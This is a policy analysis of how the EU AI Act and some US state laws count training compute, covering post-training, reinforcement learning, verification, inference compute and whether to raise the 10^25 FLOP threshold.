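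Regulators could also estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. The relationship between scores and compute is strongest for pre-training, and post-training weakens it. For example, Tülu 405B's preference training raised its average score using a tiny fraction of the compute that pre-training took. A model that performs unusually well for its declared total may have had undeclared training, or just a good post-training recipe. Regulators can therefore use scores to help decide which providers to question, but not to determine how much compute is missing.

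Whistleblowers are probably the best source on post-training. Employees may know how many rollouts the company discarded, or whether it left a whole stage out of its report. The AI Act already applies the EU's whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. But someone with the right knowledge has to come forward, and in a large company few people may know the total.

The Commission can also evaluate models itself. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describes a draft regulation on how the Commission would do this, including how it would select independent experts. Testing a finished model can show its capabilities, but not how many operations were used to train it.

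### Finding undeclared training

A provider could also fail to declare a model at all. To find such providers, Erben and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies to identify their largest customers, and keeping a map of large computing clusters based on public reports, chip sales and, as a last resort, satellite images. Such a map shows who could train a model above the threshold, but not whether the chips are being used for pre-training, reinforcement learning or serving users.

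It would also miss many sites. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, that many chips can perform 10^25 operations in about a month. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located the sites of only 15%. It looked only for large sites. Post-training an existing model can take much less compute than building one, so it can also happen at smaller sites, which are harder to find.

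Chips that securely record their own activity could address both understated totals and undeclared runs. Erben and colleagues say the technology isn't available yet and would need worldwide cooperation.

### What developers publish

According to the European Commission's FAQ, providers have to document their training compute and give the documents to the AI Office on request. EU law doesn't require them to publish it. Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it was unusual for developers to report their training compute, and that those who did often didn't explain their method.

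Most disclosures about post-training in 2026 have been partial. Cursor gives a ratio for Composer 1.5 but no total, and research projects such as Glasseek and DEEPRUBRIC report chip-hours.

Outside estimates are correspondingly wide. Epoch AI's probable range for Claude Opus 4 covers a factor of four, far more than the 30% that the Commission allows a provider. Even the number of regulated models is uncertain. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might be. Forecasts for the higher threshold, 10^25 FLOP, are even less certain. Erben and colleagues projected how many models would exceed it at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their uncertainty ranges ran from a low of 25 models to a high of 2,007.

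## Should post-training compute count in full, in part or under its own threshold?

The EU and the three American states add post-training compute to pre-training compute in a single total. A law could instead count post-training only above a minimum share, or give it a separate threshold. Some critics doubt that any total of training compute can still identify the most capable models. There is also a dispute in the EU over whether 10^25 FLOP is still the right threshold. That dispute overlaps with the debate over how to count post-training, because counting more stages has much the same effect as lowering the threshold.

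### One total for every stage

Nobody can reliably predict which training stage will use the most compute in a few years. When the EU drafted its AI Act, post-training usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training. By 2026, Cursor was reporting a model that used more compute in post-training than in pre-training. Erben and colleagues say that a year before their study, they probably wouldn't have expected developers to move so much compute into post-training. They therefore recommend counting everything that contributes directly to parameter updates unless a stated criterion excludes it. Such a law doesn't need an amendment every time training methods change.

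A single total is also easier to measure, because chip records don't separate the work of simultaneous jobs. To leave one technique out of the count, a provider might have to run it on separate chips, which can slow training. Erben and colleagues therefore advise against excluding particular techniques.

The main practical objection to full counting is that it includes so much trivial fine-tuning that no regulator could track it all. Pistillo and Villalobos point out in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) that the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than a million models at the end of 2024, including over 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama.

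But this is mostly a problem of deciding who is responsible for a modified model. A provider that adds 1% to its own total has very little extra work. Full counting is therefore practical for a provider's own training, as long as the law sets a minimum for outside companies that modify the model, such as the EU's one-third criterion.

A single total also gives every operation equal weight. If a developer merges two separately trained models, the total includes the compute used to train both, but the merged model's abilities don't grow in proportion. Erben and colleagues worry that thresholds could discourage research into methods that need a lot of compute now but might be valuable later. This effect is probably small when crossing the threshold leads only to an evaluation, but it would be much larger under a law that banned training above the threshold.

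### A minimum share of 15%

Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting fine-tuning only if it takes more than 15% as much compute as the original training, with multiple rounds added together. They wanted the United States to adopt this rule under Executive Order 14110, which had no provision on fine-tuning. They aimed to separate retraining that gives a model new general abilities from ordinary adjustments, such as teaching it to follow instructions. They set the boundary at the smallest improvement that researchers could reliably detect.

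They calculated this figure from a scaling law for pre-training and did no fine-tuning experiments. The law comes from a 2022 paper about Chinchilla, a language model from DeepMind. From the paper's data, they estimate that a model's loss has a standard deviation of about 1%. To be 95% sure that more training has improved the model, they therefore look for a fall in loss of about 2%. They then assume that loss is proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.15, so

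new compute / old compute = 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144.

A 2% improvement takes 14.4% more compute, which they round up to 15% to avoid false positives.

The result depends heavily on the exponent. A 2% improvement would take 22% more compute if the exponent were 0.10 instead of 0.15, and 50% more if it were 0.05. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* estimated about 0.05. The estimates differ partly because the Chinchilla formula treats some of the loss as a constant that no amount of training can remove, so the formula's exponent describes only the rest. If the 2% refers to the whole loss, as it seems to, 14.4% is too low even for ordinary continued pre-training.

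The 15% rule would rarely change a provider's legal class. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 operations, pre-training took 9 × 10^25 and fine-tuning took 1.2 × 10^25. Fine-tuning is 13% of pre-training, so the 15% rule excludes it and the total stays at 9 × 10^25. If everything counts, the total is 1.02 × 10^26, which is over the threshold. The two rules can give different results only when pre-training took between 8.7 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations. Below that range, the total can reach the threshold only if fine-tuning exceeds 15% of pre-training compute, and then it counts under both rules.

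The rule would mainly reduce record-keeping. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 15% of the cost of a 10^26 run is over $15 million, which only large organisations can afford. They also write that models developed with 1.5 × 10^25 operations would fall within the American threshold under their rule. This doesn't follow, because fine-tuning would have to add another 8.5 × 10^25 operations to reach 10^26.

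The evidence for 15% does not apply well to reinforcement learning for reasoning. The Chinchilla law describes how accurately a model predicts the next token of ordinary text. Reinforcement learning can greatly raise a model's scores on difficult problems even if those predictions hardly improve.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero, for example, improved from 10% to 71% on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, according to Epoch AI. Khatri and colleagues put the compute for this training at 3.75% of pre-training compute, so none of it would count under the proposed 15% minimum.

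The curve that Khatri and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also doesn't support using a share of pre-training compute, because its formula doesn't include pre-training compute. Researchers could look for the smallest detectable improvement on such a curve, but the result would apply only to a particular model and set of problems.

There are exceptions even for ordinary fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos show three families of models whose test scores improved after fine-tuning that used less than 10% of the original compute. They also cite research in which a different mix of training objectives greatly improved performance with only 0.1% to 1% of the original compute. They still argue that fine-tuning usually adjusts a model's general abilities without adding much to them. That was a fair description of instruction tuning in 2024, but it's much less convincing for reasoning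 training, which has raised scores in both mathematics and science. The 15% rule could still work as a minimum for outside companies that do ordinary fine-tuning, but it shouldn't exclude a developer's reinforcement learning.

### A separate threshold for post-training

Post-training could also have its own, lower threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international AI agreements and note that some specify compute thresholds. One draft agreement reportedly limits total training to 10^24 FLOP and post-training to 10^23 FLOP. Such an agreement would prohibit training above these limits, whereas crossing the EU threshold only brings extra duties.

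Under these limits, a developer that pre-trained a model with 3 × 10^23 FLOP could not use 2 × 10^23 on reinforcement learning, because that is twice the post-training limit, even though the total would be only half the overall limit. A developer that keeps adding post-training to any model pre-trained with less than 9 × 10^23 FLOP reaches the post-training limit before the overall limit. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1 and R1-Zero would probably have been within the post-training limit, but their base model, DeepSeek-V3, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the overall limit.

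The reason for a lower limit is that a unit of reasoning training can add more capability than a unit of pre-training. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, the version of o1 that reasons for longest. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest problems in MATH, a mathematics benchmark. Epoch AI thinks the reasoning training probably took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training, and that the same amount of further pre-training would barely have changed the scores. The Chinchilla exponent supports the second claim, since 10% more compute would reduce the loss by at most 1.4%.

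However, Epoch AI had to guess o1's base model and training compute, and its comparison combines the effects of training and inference, since o1-high writes out much more reasoning before it answers and so gets some of its advantage from inference compute. R1-Zero is better evidence because DeepSeek published its chip-hours, which imply much less compute than Epoch AI had assumed and therefore a larger gain per operation. But R1-Zero also learned to write longer answers, so its results don't completely separate the effect of training from that of inference either.

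Both examples cover a developer's first use of reasoning training on a model, and later rounds will probably add less. On Khatri and colleagues' curve with B equal to 1, a run that uses C_mid achieves half the possible gain. Using the same amount of compute again adds 17 percentage points, and a third equal amount adds 8. The advantage over pre-training therefore shrinks as a developer continues on the same model and data. A ratio of ten to one between the two limits may suit the start of reasoning training but be too strict later.

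A separate threshold, unlike a single total, also makes the boundary between stages legally important. Meta, for example, treated the mid-training stage of its Code World Model as neither pre-training nor post-training. If such a stage took 5 × 10^23 FLOP, it would be within the draft agreement's limits if counted as pre-training but five times the limit if counted as post-training.

A law could keep one total but give reinforcement learning more weight, which would avoid a boundary between permitted and prohibited stages. If each operation of reinforcement learning counted ten times, a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training and 3 × 10^23 of reinforcement learning would have a weighted total of 1.1 × 10^25. The law would still have to distinguish the stages, though, and any weight a legislature chose now would be little better than a guess. Epoch AI suggests that the benefit of reasoning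 training could depend on how good the base model and the reward model are, and says researchers understand these interactions poorly.

A separate threshold would be more useful for notification than for prohibition. Suppose the EU kept its threshold of 10^25 for total compute and also required providers to report any post-training above 10^24. A provider that used 8 × 10^24 on pre-training and 1.5 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning would have to report, although its total of 9.5 × 10^24 would be below the main threshold. The Commission could then ask for test results before deciding whether to designate the model. An outside company that fine-tunes a model could also apply this threshold without knowing how much compute the original model took. Notification would take providers little effort, so it would matter less if the threshold were somewhat too high or too low.

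### Capability that no training total includes

Even a complete count of pre-training and post-training leaves out other compute that affects what a model can do. Epoch AI gives several examples:

- DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of its parent model's capabilities. It had 40% fewer parameters and took only 3% as much training compute.
- For Microsoft's phi-4, generating synthetic data with GPT-4o used compute equal to about 25% of the pre-training budget. Epoch AI calls this a relatively extreme case.
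- Moonshot AI used models to create whole practice environments for its Kimi K2 model, including tools, tasks and marking criteria.
- OpenAI researchers gave much of the credit for their system's gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad to reward models and a "universal verifier", which judged its answers.

A broader definition of training compute can deal with some of this. The EU total already includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data, but not the compute used to train reward models or the parent models used in distillation. Better algorithms are a harder problem. If a new method gives the same performance with half the operations, the total falls by half no matter how many training stages the law counts.

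Inference compute is even harder to account for. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters writes a 1,000-token answer. At 2 operations per parameter per token, this takes 2 × 10^14 FLOP. If the model reasons for 100,000 tokens first, the answer takes about 2 × 10^16 FLOP and may well be better, but the model's training compute stays the same. Tools can also improve a model's results without adding to its training compute. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's o3 performed significantly better with tools than without them. It also cites Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product, which makes a Claude model much more useful by connecting it to external tools and databases.

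*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned early about how a shift away from pre-training could affect regulation. While pre-training was the main source of progress, regulators could concentrate on the few companies able to afford the largest runs. If other methods become more important, more companies may be able to build advanced models, and regulators will have to identify those companies before they can oversee them. Caputo doubted that the AI Act would cover reasoning models properly unless regulators interpreted "cumulative compute" quite broadly. The European Commission's guidelines have since largely resolved this for training by counting rollouts as well as parameter updates, but they don't count the compute a finished model uses to reason for its users.

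Erben and colleagues, who defend compute thresholds, concede that the correlation between pre-training compute and capabilities has weakened. They attribute this to reasoning at inference time, synthetic data and models that learn from their own attempts. They write that compute thresholds would become ineffective if developers kept the same base models and greatly improved them with post-training that needs little compute, but in 2025 they saw no sign of this.

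The evidence since then is mixed. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, which suggests that total compute is becoming a less reliable guide to a model's abilities. But Cursor improved Composer by scaling up reinforcement learning 20-fold on the same base model. Total compute grew along with the model's abilities, so a full count would at least reflect the change. The weakening link between compute and abilities that Erben and colleagues describe is therefore partly a reason to count post-training compute, not only a reason to abandon compute as a measure.

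They would leave inference out of the threshold because it happens after the developer has finished the model. This isn't very convincing for models such as ChatGPT's, where the developer also runs the model and decides how long it may reason. A better argument is that inference compute isn't a fixed property of a model. The total used to serve customers mostly reflects popularity, so a weak model with many users could have a higher total than a strong one with few. Compute per answer tracks capability more closely, but a company can change it in a day. Regulators can handle this more easily by requiring tests at the longest reasoning time the provider plans to offer, and new tests if the provider later increases it.

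*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines what regulators could do once models are in use. It classifies twenty mechanisms as monitoring, verification or enforcement, and rates how ready each one is. One example is checking the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Major providers already make commercial use of the technology behind fifteen of the twenty.

That number is little help in judging whether a regulator could rely on the mechanisms, because the rating covers only whether the technology is available. The author assigned the ratings, and a second person who checked seven of them gave the same rating on five. Monitoring individual requests also affects users' privacy much more than recording a training run does, and Ansari considers the law on this less developed than the technology. The paper therefore shows that governing inference is technically plausible, but not that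 governments could soon replace training thresholds with it.

Few defenders of thresholds claim that training compute determines capability, a claim Ansari calls false at the frontier. Erben and colleagues want to use compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and Epoch AI expects frontier capabilities to keep appearing among the models with the most compute. A weakened correlation between compute and capability can still be good enough for choosing which models to examine, but it's much less adequate for declaring every model below the threshold safe.

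### Tests, costs and rules for companies

The most direct alternative is to regulate models according to what they can do. Capability tests would make the debate about which training stages to count unnecessary, since it wouldn't matter whether an ability came from pre-training, distillation or a better algorithm. But scores depend on how testers phrase their questions, and most benchmarks cover only a narrow subject. A developer might also deliberately make a model underperform. Erben and colleagues add that a low score may mean only that testers failed to bring out an ability, and they suggest combining many benchmarks into a single score to reduce the effect of any one test.

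Tests also come too late for a rule that must apply before pre-training. They are more useful before a later round of reinforcement learning. Their results won't show exactly what the training will add, but a regulator could use them to decide how closely to supervise that round.

A threshold set in money would avoid the need to count operations. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount of compute a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.35 a year. At that rate, the money that buys 10^25 FLOP today would buy about 4.5 × 10^25 in five years. The FLOP equivalent of a fixed cost threshold would therefore rise without any decision by the regulator, which is helpful if the aim is to follow the largest models. It would be difficult to decide which costs to include, however, since salaries and experiments can be a large part of a project's cost.

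A cost threshold would also weight reinforcement learning differently than a FLOP threshold does. If chips run at 30% of peak speed in pre-training and 10% in reinforcement learning, each operation of reinforcement learning costs three times as much, so it would count three times as much toward a cost threshold. This may be an improvement, since reasoning training seems to add more capability per operation, but only by coincidence, because the extra weight comes from underused chips. It would disappear if developers learned to generate rollouts more efficiently.

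The American state laws already use revenue to decide which frontier developers have the heaviest duties. Revenue is easy to check, and using it protects small companies, but it doesn't measure how capable a particular model is. A new laboratory with large investors and few customers could build one of the most capable models. Revenue is therefore a better guide to which duties a company can afford than to which models are dangerous.

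Epoch AI also suggests regulating organisations or particular uses of AI, though it doesn't describe either in detail. Under a rule for organisations, a company that spent more than a certain amount on developing AI would have to assess the risks of all its advanced models. The regulator wouldn't have to decide whether a discarded rollout counts, or whether an update is a new model. The rule could also cover experiments and models that the company uses only internally, which would be a considerable advantage because final training runs are often a small part of a company's research compute.

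A company rule would need its own threshold, and it could miss a small company that substantially modifies a powerful open model. It would also cover harmless models made by large companies, unless the duties depended on each model's abilities. Rules for particular uses are weak for a different reason: a general-purpose model can do things its developer never planned or advertised. Company rules would therefore work best alongside a compute threshold, which can catch a large model from a company nobody was watching.

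### Pressure to raise the EU threshold

The EU's 10^25 threshold covers more models every year because training runs keep growing. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models will exceed it. They first project that the world's total compute for AI will grow about fourfold a year. They then assume that developers will use 40% of it to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divide this training compute among large and small models in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023.

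| | Public models in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

These forecasts are very uncertain. The data ends before reasoning models became common and includes only models that Epoch AI considers notable. Some models in the forecasts won't be available in the EU, and others may be image or video generators outside the rules for general-purpose models. The forecasts also leave out versions that other companies modify. Kumar and Manning count post-training as training compute but treat synthetic data generation as a separate use, so somewhat more models would cross the threshold under the EU's broader total.

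The European Commission has limited capacity to examine them. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began. With 165 models, each employee would have more than four. The actual workload would probably be smaller, because the Commission can treat several versions of a company's model as a single model. But the unit could hardly examine every model in depth.

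Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26, arguing that 10^25 covers too many models, including some from earlier generations that probably don't pose systemic risks. The AI Act's comparison with the most advanced models also supports a higher threshold, since Grok 4 probably took far more compute than a model just above 10^25.

The case against raising the threshold is that developers can now do more with the same compute. A new model trained with 10^25 FLOP may be more capable than a 2023 model that used the same amount, particularly after reasoning training. The threshold should therefore fall if the aim is to cover every model above a fixed level of danger, but rise if the aim is to examine the models closest to the frontier. Erben and colleagues call this choice an open question for policymakers, although their own recommendation clearly favours following the frontier.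 They also point out that society may learn to cope with a once-dangerous capability, another reason to raise the threshold.

Under the Act, the Commission can amend the threshold through a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation, without reopening the whole law. Article 51(3) allows changes for reasons such as algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware. Algorithmic improvements mostly support a lower threshold, but better hardware supports a higher one if the aim is to spare smaller developers, because it makes 10^25 operations cheaper.

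Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the threshold and adding a way to rebut a classification. The Commission planned to brief member states on 18 September 2025 and preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital rules.

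By early October 2026, the threshold had apparently not changed. The Commission had listed a review among its priorities for the year, but in April Bertuzzi reported that it still hadn't committed to an update. A regulation amending the AI Act entered into force on 27 July. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, it postponed duties for high-risk systems but not for general-purpose models. Providers of models above 10^25 FLOP therefore have to comply while the review is unresolved.

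Raising the threshold poses another difficulty. Erben and colleagues rely on the Commission's power to designate dangerous models that fall below it. But LexisNexis reports that an internal note gave the threshold review higher priority than work on the criteria for systemic risk. If those are the criteria for designating models individually, the Commission could raise the threshold before it has a well-developed way to identify dangerous models below it.

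A single increase in the threshold would also become outdated. If the training compute of the largest models continues to grow four- to fivefold a year, it will increase tenfold in about 17 to 20 months. According to Kumar and Manning's median forecasts, by the end of 2028 a threshold of 10^26 would still cover about half as many models as the current one.

The EU could instead link the threshold to the largest known training run, for example by setting it at a tenth of that run's compute. With Grok 4 as the largest, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. Kumar and Manning expect a rule like this to cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, which a small evaluation unit could manage much more easily. But a provider might not know before training whether the law would cover its model, because another company could announce a larger one in the meantime. Erben and colleagues warn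 that leading companies could also influence the threshold by choosing what to disclose. In their summary, the researchers recommend reviewing the threshold twice a year, but in their detailed chapter they lean towards continuous assessment by a dedicated body.

### Counting more while raising the number

Counting post-training compute increases the number of models the law covers, while raising the threshold reduces it. The table shows how much pre-training compute a model needs to reach the threshold under different rules.

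| Rule | Post-training is 5% of pre-training | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25, pre-training only | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| 10^25, both stages | 9.5 × 10^24 | 6.7 × 10^24 | 5.0 × 10^24 |
| 10^26, both stages | 9.5 × 10^25 | 6.7 × 10^25 | 5.0 × 10^25 |

If typical post-training compute grew from 5% to 100% of pre-training compute, total compute would almost double. A regulator that counted both stages would then have to raise the threshold by a factor of about 1.9 to cover the same number of models. Raising it to 10^26 would be a much larger increase, so it would remove many more models than full counting adds.

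However, counting post-training compute and raising the threshold don't cancel out for individual models. Suppose one model has 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training and almost no post-training, while another has 9 × 10^24 of each. A threshold of 10^25 covers only the first model if only pre-training counts, but covers both models if post-training counts too. Raising the threshold to 1.75 × 10^25 then leaves only the second model above it, with a total of 1.8 × 10^25.

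If reasoning training adds more capability per operation, the second model is probably more capable, so a full count with a moderately higher threshold would be a better way to select models than the old count and threshold. A threshold of 10^26 would cover neither model, so the Commission would have to find the second one through tests or a separate notification rule for large amounts of post-training.
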